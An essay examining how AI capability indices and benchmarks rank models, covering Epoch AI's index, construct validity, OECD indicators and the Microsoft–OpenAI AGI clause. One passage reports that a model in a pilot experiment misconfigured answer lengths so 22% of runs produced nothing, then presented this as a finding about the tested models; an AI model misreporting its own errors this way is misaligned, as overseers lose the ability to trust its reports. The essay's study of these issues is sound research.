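In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark where GPT-6 Astra was expected to score 50%, that lead would give Fable 5.2 about 60% with WeirdML's slope and 74% with ARC-AGI's. The formula predicts that both models would score above 99% on ARC-AGI itself, so that benchmark can no longer separate them.

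The scores also change after a model's release, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, listed Fable 5.1 at 166, and by November GPT-6 Astra had 169. These revisions are as large as some of the gaps used to rank the leading models.

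A statistical method introduced in November lets Epoch AI attach probabilities to comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and the chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%. Both figures assume that there is a single capability and that Epoch AI's benchmarks measure it. They don't include the chance that someone else's benchmarks would give a different order. In a separate index that Lee calculated from software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164, so a software company could reasonably prefer Fable 5.1 even though it ranked lower overall.

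Technical choices also affect the results, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The ECI formula never predicts a perfect score, so Epoch AI lowers scores of 100% to 99.9% before fitting it. Taken alone, a score of 99.9% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, but 99% would put it only 22 points above. This cap plays much the same role as the floor Fourati substituted for GPT-5's zero in memory storage.

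Epoch AI's staff choose the benchmarks for the index, looking for ones that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". They don't set the weights by hand, which makes the index look more neutral than a table of chosen percentages. The fitting gives most influence to benchmarks whose scores rise reliably with the ability inferred from the whole collection. If Epoch AI added a test of tact, and tact had little to do with coding or mathematics, the test would get a shallow slope or a large allowance for error. It would then barely affect the ranking, even for people who care most about tact. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a plan to let users pick their own subset of the benchmarks "in case you disagree with our choices".

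### Rankings that carry over when scores do not

The best case for comparing systems without agreeing on what a test measures comes from *ImageNot* (2024), by Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt. They built a collection of labelled pictures as large as ImageNet, the dataset researchers had long used to compare image-recognition programs, but drastically different in other ways. Accuracy usually drops sharply after even a small change to a dataset, but when they trained and tested well-known program designs on the new pictures, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

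This result doesn't depend on any theory of what ImageNet measures. If two very different datasets produce the same ranking, people who dislike the goals behind one can use the other and reach the same conclusion. The choice between them is then mostly a matter of convention, at least for ranking.

But Salaudeen and Hardt trained each design on the new pictures before testing it, so they were comparing ways of learning rather than finished products. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt compared 61 language models on 24 benchmarks, with and without such training. Without it, the rankings often conflicted, even between benchmarks of similar skills. When they first trained every model in the same way on each benchmark's type of task, the rankings agreed much better.

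Someone choosing a model to train further can rely on the more stable ranking. That ranking is less useful to a clinic that will use a model as it comes, because the clinic needs to know what the model can do without extra training. So even the ranking-stability defence requires deciding whether to compare models' present performance or their potential.

### Where benchmarks disagree

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks agree across a wider range of subjects. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and excluded eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one's designers said it measured. If these labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark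 do.

For capabilities, rankings agreed about as well between concepts as within them, with summarisation as an exception. It would therefore make little difference to a ranking whether a standard drew more on reasoning or on knowledge, which is reassuring for someone who only wants a ranking. But the benchmarks may not be measuring separate abilities at all, which should worry anyone who wants a profile of them. However, Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before making these comparisons, and it may have hidden real differences.

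Agreement was much weaker for safety. Benchmarks of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others in the same group. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks also had a strong tendency to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise a model for turning down harmless requests. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child might care more about refusal, while a toxicologist whose legitimate questions keep being rejected might care more about over-refusal. Choosing between these benchmarks is close to choosing between the parent's goal and the toxicologist's, and the choice changes how the models rank.

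An AGI standard can avoid this conflict by testing only capabilities. Its ranking will then be more stable, but only because it leaves out the part of the comparison that people with different goals are most likely to disagree about.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks that Desai and colleagues found had nothing to do with the concept the benchmarks were meant to measure. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the passage. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format also predicted agreement about twice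 as strongly as a shared concept. Two benchmarks may rank models alike partly because both use multiple-choice questions, or because another language model marks the answers to both.

### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

Even when benchmarks correlate highly on average, two systems with similar scores on one can differ widely on another. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) compares them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. People graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, though no model met the standard on any task.

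*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in October, with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Graders scored each model by the share of their requirements that its work met. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%, which Hong and colleagues stress is still a failure because a manager would reject the work or send it back. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing. Although the two models had the same average, the index in November gave Astra a 99% chance of being the more capable one. The index and the graders therefore disagreed about two pairs of models. The index rated one pair as equal when the graders found a large gap, and clearly favored one model in the other pair when the graders found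 no gap.

These results are compatible with the index, which estimates performance across many benchmarks and allows the order to differ between them. When Zhu predicted scores on a work benchmark from the average of the others, his errors were typically about half a standard deviation. This suggests that two models with identical averages could easily differ by two-thirds of a standard deviation on the next benchmark.

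The hand-graded test also has limits. The October round had only 11 tasks, so one or two of them could have moved the averages noticeably. The graders also applied one research institute's standards. In October they marked down a chart by Fable 5.1 as cluttered compared with the simple one an Epoch AI designer had made, but another organisation might have wanted the extra detail.

A test with a different purpose put the same two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite calling it bad at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks in fields where the firm thinks the most advanced models will matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and it deliberately leaves out government and real estate. The firm argues that it is a mistake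 to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because many kinds of work can't justify the cost of the best models. This selection is sensible for people who follow the frontier of AI, but it is a poor one for a town council, whose work it excludes.

So whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 is ahead depends on which of these tests we use. Both models could still score far above GPT-4 on all three. We can infer from high correlations that rankings are neutral when the gaps between models are large, but not when leading models are close, and those close comparisons attract the most attention.

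### What a general factor does not show

Agreement between benchmarks does not show that they measure general intelligence. Psychologists have argued about this inference since Spearman proposed *g*. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate without any general ability behind them. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small, unrelated abilities of equal importance, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis will then find a strong general factor, even though there is no general ability in this example.

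Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006. Abilities that start out independent may strengthen one another. For example, reading enlarges a child's vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Correlations then develop over time without a common cause at the start. Both explanations can account for the pattern Spearman observed, so we can't determine from it alone which is correct.

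AI researchers are better placed than psychologists to test a suspected cause because they can change it and observe the effect. When they make models larger and train them on more text, scores on many tasks rise together. This is good evidence that the scores have a common cause in the size of the model and the amount of training, but calling that cause intelligence requires a further argument. Kearns points out that human populations have no equivalent of these scaling effects, so methods that suit people may mislead researchers who apply them to models.

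A factor also describes only the systems in the sample. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall in an informative range, and it warns that highly specialised models may get a low rating despite being very capable in their own field. Zhu likewise limits his conclusions to the leading models that had been tested on all twelve benchmarks. If researchers added chess programs, AlphaFold and warehouse robots, and ran every test on them, many of the correlations would shrink, because a chess program, for example, would come first at chess and last at nearly everything else. A strong general factor among language models therefore doesn't show that all capable machines must be good at the same things.

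### Neutral tests or shared goals

The agreement could mean that the choice of benchmarks hardly matters because they all depend on a common ability. It could also mean that developers have been working towards the same set of abilities. If most AI companies train every new model for coding, mathematics and office work, scores on all three will rise from one release to the next, even if progress in one contributes nothing to the others. Zhu's finding that the leading factor tracks release dates fits both explanations.

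Early language models provide evidence for a common ability across tasks. They learnt only to predict the next word of ordinary text, but Kearns describes how larger ones also improved at summarising, drawing inferences and judging whether a review was favourable. Their developers hadn't trained them separately for each task. But the common ability was always going to cover some kinds of task better than others, because the text came mostly from the internet, where there is plenty of argument and computer code but little from which a model could learn how a loose screw feels.

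There is also evidence for shared goals. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would inflate some models' scores. An experiment by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt showed that rankings agree better after every model has had the same preparation. If the leading companies all prepare for the same well-known benchmarks, they may have created similar conditions for Zhu's twelve. Benchmarks also tend to omit the same things. Hong and colleagues note that designers often restrict benchmarks to work that is easy to grade, and in their own tests the models did worse at open-ended tasks.

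The best way to distinguish between the explanations would be to test models on useful tasks that no developer had trained for and that were as unlike existing benchmarks as possible. If the models ranked in their usual order, a common ability would be the better explanation. Epoch AI's office tasks come closer to this test than most benchmarks do, and the top models did not keep their usual order on them. This is a reason to doubt that there is a common ability, but there were too few tasks and models to disprove it.

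People whose goals are well represented in the benchmarks can rely on the agreement whichever explanation is right. A bank and a university may want different things from AI, but if coding tests and science exams both rank one model well above another, neither has much reason to object to the other's test. A care home that wants patience and gentle handling can't rely on the agreement in the same way, because none of the correlated benchmarks tests for either. The agreement could also end without any change to the benchmarks. If one leading company turned to household robots and another to drug discovery, their systems would develop different strengths, and which one ranked first would begin to depend on the test.

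## What evidence a comparison needs and how it can be reported

Correlations between benchmarks are only part of the evidence needed to treat a score as a measure of reasoning or general intelligence. Psychologists call the degree to which evidence supports such an interpretation construct validity. Construct validity can be poor even when the scoring software works as designed. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which found that an agent could pass 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks by doing nothing, and so without showing any skill at booking flights.

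### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about content shows whether a test covers the whole construct or only the parts that are easy to score. In an analysis Caban describes, researchers sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities of concern under the European Union's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the Act, 61.6% was about models' tendency to make things up and 31.2% was about how reliably they perform. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, so even a perfect score would give a regulator no evidence about those dangers.

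Convergent evidence shows whether tests of the same construct agree. If two benchmarks both measure gender bias, their gender questions should rank models in a similar order. Desai and colleagues found that the rankings from a benchmark's gender questions were closer to those from its own race questions than to those from another benchmark's gender questions. The benchmark's design affected the rankings more than the kind of bias it was supposed to measure.

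Discriminant evidence shows whether results from tests of different constructs differ as much as they should. In one fairness test, DecodingTrust-Fair, a model uses details such as a person's age, education, race and gender to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model loses marks if its predictions differ between groups. Desai and colleagues found that scores on this test were more strongly related to scores on knowledge benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks, but models that scored higher on knowledge tended to score lower on fairness. They suggest that a model with more knowledge of real inequality may predict larger gaps between groups. If so, a model could score well on fairness because it lacks that knowledge.

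Predictive evidence shows whether scores forecast something outside the test. Reynolds cites a 2026 study in which Jung and colleagues gave language models psychological questionnaires written for people. The answers were related to one another much as theory predicts, which is convergent evidence. For example, sexism and racism had a correlation of 0.47. But the questionnaires did not rank the models in the same order as their behaviour on matching tasks. For sexism and racism the two orders ran in opposite directions, so anyone relying on the convergent evidence alone would have picked the wrong models.

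### How often designers provide it

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest survey of these practices, *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts in the two fields read the 522 articles and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. For each one, the reviewers answered 21 questions about how the designers had defined what they wanted to measure, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and justified their claims.

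Most of the articles (78.2%) gave definitions, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Counting the articles that gave none, about 59% of the benchmarks lacked an agreed definition. Nearly half of the articles (46.6%) gave no evidence of construct validity, though the reviewers were fairly lenient and accepted evidence such as a designer's suggestion that the tasks captured what users wanted. Only 16% of the articles gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so most gave readers no way to tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

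These percentages depend on judgement. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The survey also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that people now cite in arguments about AGI.

A benchmark may work well even if nobody has checked it, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude from the survey that many benchmarks are "largely useless". Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. They are less satisfied when people treat the same scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Whether a score has enough support therefore depends on what someone concludes from it.

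### Whether validity includes values

Psychologists disagree about whether the values and consequences attached to a test are part of its validity. Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, thought they were. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) explains that he wanted researchers to validate the inferences people draw from a score, not the test itself. For him, validity included the value implications of the score's name. For example, a high score on a test of how readily people change their minds sounds better if the designers call the trait "flexibility" rather than "indecision". Validity also included the social consequences of using the score, but harm counted against it only if a fault in the measurement caused the harm.

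Messick would require the designers of an AGI standard to defend the name "general intelligence" and find out what people do with the scores. Suppose a firm dismisses its clerks because a model has passed the standard. If the model then loses track of customers' cases because it has poor long-term memory, which the standard never tested, the harm counts against the standard's validity. If the model does the work well, the clerks' loss is just as real, but it isn't evidence that the measurement is faulty.

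Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 for a much narrower concept of validity. On their definition, a test is a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand, regardless of how people use the reading. They argued that people should still judge the consequences of testing, but separately from validity.

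This definition keeps values out of validity, but general intelligence would have to be a real attribute of AI systems that causes their scores, and strong correlations alone can't establish that. A total like the one Hendrycks and colleagues calculate has a further problem, because it is just the sum of its parts. Desai and colleagues mention a medical parallel, the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition that need not be correlated. A midwife can use the total without believing that one hidden quality causes all five signs. An AGI total could be useful in the same way without being a valid measure of general intelligence in Borsboom's sense.

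Michael Kane treated validity as a property of a stated interpretation and use of test scores. Anyone proposing a use has to set out the steps from the test answers to the conclusion, and more ambitious steps need stronger evidence. On this view, asking whether an AGI standard is valid makes sense only if its use is specified. The claim that system A will beat system B on more questions of the same kind needs fairly little support, while the claim that A can replace an accountant needs a great deal. A contested goal becomes part of the stated use, and people who reject the goal can still accept the evidence, as with Hempel's conditional judgements.

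Much of this dispute is about what "valid" should mean, since Borsboom and his colleagues did not dismiss consequences. Their condition is the right one for an unqualified claim that A is more intelligent than B, because that is a claim about an attribute. Kane's approach is more useful to people who want to buy or regulate AI systems. But it doesn't remove Messick's worry about names, because readers may remember the word "intelligence" and forget the stated use.

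### Matching evidence to claims

Researchers have already applied Kane's approach to AI. Reynolds describes a 2025 framework by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues that links each measurement to the claim someone wants to base on it and distinguishes the forms of validity evidence involved. It also allows for cases where the people making claims from a measurement did not produce it.

Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and different claims based on that score need different evidence. To claim that the model would do about as well on similar problems, one needs a representative set of problems that did not leak into its training data. The claim that it would help mathematicians with their research requires predictive evidence from actual research, and the claim that it reasons better than GPT-5.5 requires convergent and discriminant evidence from other tests. Epoch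 AI, which ran the test, could limit itself to the claim about similar problems, but it couldn't stop an advertiser from making the claim about reasoning.

Reynolds adds that two well-supported claims may not support the conclusion people draw from combining them. In his hypothetical example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the examiner supplies the relevant texts, and another study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a legal research tool. Together, these findings don't show that the reviewed memos are nearly always sound. If the tool overlooks a decisive case in 20% of requests, one memo in five would be seriously wrong even though both studies were correct. The benchmark doesn't test the model's ability to search for cases, and the lawyers can't be relied on to notice the omission because they check only the citations in the draft.

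Some vendors have made a similar mistake, advertising legal research tools as free of invented material because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, who found that LexisNexis's and Thomson Reuters's tools each gave answers containing invented material to more than 17% of queries.

To find these gaps, Reynolds proposes an audit that compares the system, cases, conditions, outcome and period wherever two studies are supposed to connect. In the hypothetical example, both studies involve "legal work", but the systems, cases and outcomes differ.

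The conclusion can fail even when all five match. In another of his examples, high-scoring systems make errors that are harder for reviewers to spot. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two systems each draft 100 memos, and reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%.

| System | Defective drafts | Expected to remain at a 90% catch rate | Actually caught | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
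| Higher benchmark score | 10 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Lower benchmark score | 40 | 4 | 39 | 1 |

The system with the higher benchmark score produces better drafts but worse final memos. The average catch rate would give the right prediction for each system only if reviewers caught both systems' errors equally well. A buyer who combined the benchmark scores with the average catch rate would choose the wrong system even if everyone agreed on the goals.

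Caban suggests a simpler calculation for the losses at each stage of an evaluation. If the tasks preserve 70% of the valid signal, the simulated users 80% and the scoring 75%, at most 42% of that signal remains. He presents this as a rule of thumb, and it is a useful warning that small faults add up. But multiplying the percentages assumes that the stages form a chain, and the calculation would not have revealed the missing cases in the legal example.

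A law firm could avoid most of the chain by testing the finished product on its own work. In Reynolds's invented results, 1 of 200 reviewed memos on termination clauses was defective, compared with 18 of 200 on notice periods. The firm had decided to accept up to 3% defective memos, so after allowing for chance, it could approve the tool for termination clauses but not for notice periods. The test doesn't show that the tool is good at legal reasoning in general, which the firm doesn't need to know.

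### Four roles for a model of human abilities

AGI proposals that borrow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, depend on a longer chain. Reynolds distinguishes four roles that the model can play:

- **Organising the content.** The model helps designers to avoid filling a test with one familiar kind of task. This doesn't require AI systems' abilities to be related to one another as people's are.
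- **Summarising the scores.** Researchers can check whether AI systems' scores show the same pattern of correlations. Reynolds cites Ilić and Gignac, who found a strong general factor in the results of 591 models on 12 tests but could not make sense of the four narrower factors beneath it.
- **Interpreting scores as capacities.** A low score for "working memory" might be taken to mean that a system lacks something like human working memory. That requires evidence about how the system produces its answers and how the supposed capacity relates to other things.
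- **Predicting and deciding.** Predictions need testing on new systems and tasks. Decisions also depend on their consequences and on who has to bear them.

Evidence that supports one conclusion does not necessarily support another equally well. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage is good evidence that it failed those tasks, but weaker evidence that it would make a bad secretary, because a secretary can rely on notes.

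Patterns among AI systems can also change quickly. Reynolds reports a preliminary analysis by Krakauer in which one dimension accounted for 92% of the variation across four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024. Its share fell to 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a second dimension, but a pattern that changes this much may not hold for the next generation of models.

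### Keeping value choices visible

Nobody can collect all this evidence for every possible use, but designers can report their results so that readers can see where a choice affected the comparison.

Evaluators can publish a profile of scores instead of a total, as Burnell and colleagues propose. But each score in a profile is still an average and may hide large changes. Reynolds describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the average score moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. Reynolds recommends keeping the results for each question and letting auditors inspect them, since someone who needs reliable answers would want to know about these changes.

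Designers who do publish a total can give its range under different weights, but they also have to choose which weights to allow. A rule that every domain must count for between 5% and 15% of the total leaves out a buyer who cares only about mathematics. That buyer should use the mathematics score instead.

A claim can also name its purpose, which has to be narrow enough to test. A reader can check "fewer defects in reviewed memos on termination clauses" by counting defects, but "better for legal work" leaves open almost everything people might dispute.

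Finally, test designers can list what they left out, as Bean and colleagues recommend. This takes little effort, and readers can quickly see whether a test omits something they need. But designers can't list what they never thought of, so it would help to have people with other goals review the list.

### The OECD's indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has tried several of these practices. In June 2025 it released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators. The indicators are meant to help governments understand what AI means for work, education and society, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. Thirty computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts helped develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them.

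Each scale runs from level 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, for systems that reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings and no total:

| Domain | Level |
|---|---|
| Language | 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 |
| Creativity | 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 |
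| Vision | 3 |
| Manipulation of objects | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 |

The table describes the best AI in each field, not any single system, so its ratings can't be used to compare two particular models. Creativity, for example, is at level 3 partly because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, while typical language models are at level 2. The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. If the OECD kept rating the best system in each field, nine specialised machines could meet that benchmark together.

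The rule for awarding a level is also unsettled. In one chapter, a system needs "most aspects" of the capability described at that level. In another, a rating means that AI can reproduce all aspects up to that level. The choice of rule affects the rating of language models, which the OECD's experts placed on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language. The models got level 3 because they met most of the description, despite weak analytical reasoning, invented facts and an inability to keep learning. Under the stricter rule, they would have been rated level 2.

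The OECD acknowledges other limitations. Experts had to fill gaps where no good tests existed, and some scales compare AI with average people while others compare it with experts. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness, left it out of the release and published the details in a technical report. Readers can therefore see at least one exclusion and debate whether it was justified.

The ratings are badly out of date because they describe AI in November 2024. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026, but in June its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no new edition. The newest addition, published in May, was a measure of how closely AI matches the requirements of different occupations.

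*The OECD AI exposure measure* explains that the measure totals the gap between AI's capabilities and an occupation's requirements across the nine domains. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support had the smallest total gap, followed by production, then food preparation and serving. The OECD cautions that a small gap is not a forecast of job losses. Like other totals, the total gap can hide a decisive weakness, such as a robot waiter's inability to carry plates. To rank occupations, the OECD had to weigh language against manipulation, which the profile had avoided.

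### One comparison written in two ways

A typical comparison of two models reads like this:

> GPT-5 is closer to AGI than GPT-4, with a score of 57% against 27%.

With the value choices made visible, it becomes:

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues defined and graded in 2025, and the same in the other three. With the domains weighted equally, GPT-5 totalled 57% and GPT-4 27%. If each domain's weight can vary from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's total ranges from 43.5% to 70.5% and GPT-4's from 15.5% to 38.5%. The results favour GPT-5 for someone who wants help with mathematics, where it scored 10 points to GPT-4's 4, but favour neither model for someone who needs a system to remember earlier conversations, because both scored 0 for storing memories. The domains leave out physical skills, safety and running costs, and the scores do not measure how well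 either model would do a particular job.

The longer version has 116 words instead of 14, which is too long for a headline, and it needs a table of the ten domain scores beside it. It is also awkward for comparing many systems, because twenty models form 190 pairs, while a single column of totals would rank them all. It still depends on choices, including which two purposes to mention.

Reporting only profiles also leaves more work to the reader, who may not do it well. Someone comparing the profiles of GPT-5 and the invented system X might count the domains in which each was ahead and find a tie, five to five. Adding up the scores would put GPT-5 ahead by a point. Neither method reflects what the reader needs the system for, and a reader in a hurry may not notice that they have chosen a method.

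Much of the extra length is unnecessary when one system dominates another. "GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains" is shorter than the usual statement and needs no weights. A fair short comparison of GPT-5 and system X would have to say that GPT-5 leads by one point under equal weights, but X leads if memory storage counts for more than about 11.5% of the total score. A buyer could use that sentence after deciding how much memory matters, but a journalist could not use it to name a winner.

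## What changes once a definition is adopted as a standard

A researcher who states every weight and exclusion behind a published score still can't control how funders, journalists and rival laboratories use it. Whether a standard promotes a goal therefore depends on how people act once they adopt it.

### From a published score to a target

Branford and Kraft describe how the rewards for high benchmark scores shape research. One laboratory publishes a record score and wins attention. Other laboratories then adjust their training data and designs to beat that score, testing after each change. Eventually people treat the score as if it were the ability itself.

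Some evidence supports each step. On attention, Branford and Kraft cite a March 2023 Forbes story about GPT-4 outscoring 90% of lawyers taking the bar exam, although an exam covers only part of what lawyers do. On training towards the test, they cite reports that developers tailored their systems to SWE-Bench, a set of software-repair tasks. OpenAI later published evidence that leading models' training data had included some of the benchmark's material.

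RealToxicityPrompts illustrates the last step. It relies on an automated service, Perspective API, to score hateful language. Researchers came to accept those scores as the standard measure of toxicity, despite the service's known biases, and built the benchmark into larger test suites. The service was about to close when Branford and Kraft wrote in August 2026.

If an AGI score became a standard, its weights would give laboratories a reason to work on some abilities over others. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, give recognising speech four times as many points as keeping a musical beat. If a month's work could take a model from zero to full marks on either, a laboratory that wanted a higher total would work on speech. Teaching a robot to walk would add nothing to the total. The weights can influence research even when no set of positive weights could reverse a ranking, as with GPT-4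 and GPT-5.

This would happen only if a high total brought money or prestige, and the evidence so far concerns individual benchmarks. Training towards a test isn't always harmful. If a laboratory built better captions for deaf people to earn the points for speech, few people would object.

### Commensuration and the law schools

In 1998, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens gave an influential account of commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into amounts on one scale. They argued that commensuration makes complicated things easy to compare by discarding information, and that people then forget that somebody chose what to discard. It also disadvantages anyone who thinks a thing has no equivalent. Espeland had studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded the Yavapai people's land. Planners wanted to value the land so they could compare options,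 but the Yavapai denied that it had a price.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones applies this account to AGI. He argues that whoever writes the scale exercises power twice, first by choosing the values it reflects and then by hiding those values behind a number.

American law schools are a well-documented example. The magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks them with a formula that combines reputation, admission test scores, graduates' employment and other measures. In 2007 Espeland and Michael Sauder described how the schools had reorganised themselves around the ranking. Some moved scholarship money from applicants who needed it to applicants with high scores. Some steered applicants with lower scores into part-time courses, because the magazine counted only full-time students' scores. Deans who thought the ranking was foolish still took part, because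 applicants and employers read it.

The magazine closed the loophole in 2009 by counting part-time students too. In 2022 Yale, which had always ranked first, stopped cooperating, partly because it thought the formula penalised schools that supported careers in public service. The magazine changed the formula within months, though a school ranked hundredth would probably have had less influence.

The law schools competed each year for a limited number of applicants with high scores, so one school's gain was largely another's loss. An AI laboratory that tries to raise its score on a mathematics benchmark, by contrast, may produce a model that really is better at mathematics. The law schools are therefore better evidence that rankings redirect effort than that they waste it.

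### The levels of driving automation

Morris and colleagues modeled their AGI levels on the self-driving levels that SAE International, an association of engineers, published in 2014. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 it drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over as long as it stays within set limits, such as one city, and a Level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. SAE presents the levels as descriptions and says that a higher level isn't necessarily better.

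Hopkins and Schwanen argued in 2021 that the levels of driving automation promote automation as the one future for transport. Their criticism is nevertheless plausible, because the scale measures only how much of the driving the vehicle does. A city that reduces traffic by running more buses makes no progress on it, and a carmaker at Level 2 looks as if it is behind one at Level 4, even if its cars are safer. Numbering the levels from 0 to 5 also encourages people to think of Level 5 as the goal.

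The scale's effect is harder to estimate. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, five years before SAE published the levels, so the levels did not start the competition to build self-driving cars. They may have influenced how officials and investors described that competition, but showing that they diverted money from buses would require estimating what would have happened without them.

Defenders of the SAE levels can also reply that engineers and regulators needed some common scale. Without one, "self-driving" could mean anything from cruise control to a car without a steering wheel, and a regulator has to know whether the driver may look away from the road. SAE has revised the definitions several times, making the levels clearer but keeping all six. The revisions therefore did not address the objection of people who would rather measure something other than automation.

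### A contract that depended on AGI

A definition has the most force when legal rights depend on it. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license Microsoft some "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract became public during Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, including the phrase "most economically valuable work".

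That wording would have given a court little to go on. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial threshold. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to generate about $100 billion for OpenAI's early investors, the most those investors could receive. Willison quotes a summary of the same report in which the systems needed only "the ability" to generate such profits. That version would have been harder to verify, because an accountant could check whether OpenAI had made the money, but the two companies could have argued for years about whether its systems were able to make it.

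Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, but the profit threshold makes more sense as a contract term, since it would have protected the early investors' returns before AGI cancelled Microsoft's rights.

Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and the companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified it. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run until 2032 and include models built after AGI. OpenAI would therefore gain some freedom if the panel verified AGI early, and Microsoft had reasons to prefer a later decision. The announcement did not name the experts or the test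 they would apply.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition of AGI and the process had not changed. The terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April removed much of the reason for having either. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights, and it stops sharing revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI pays Microsoft a capped share of its own revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

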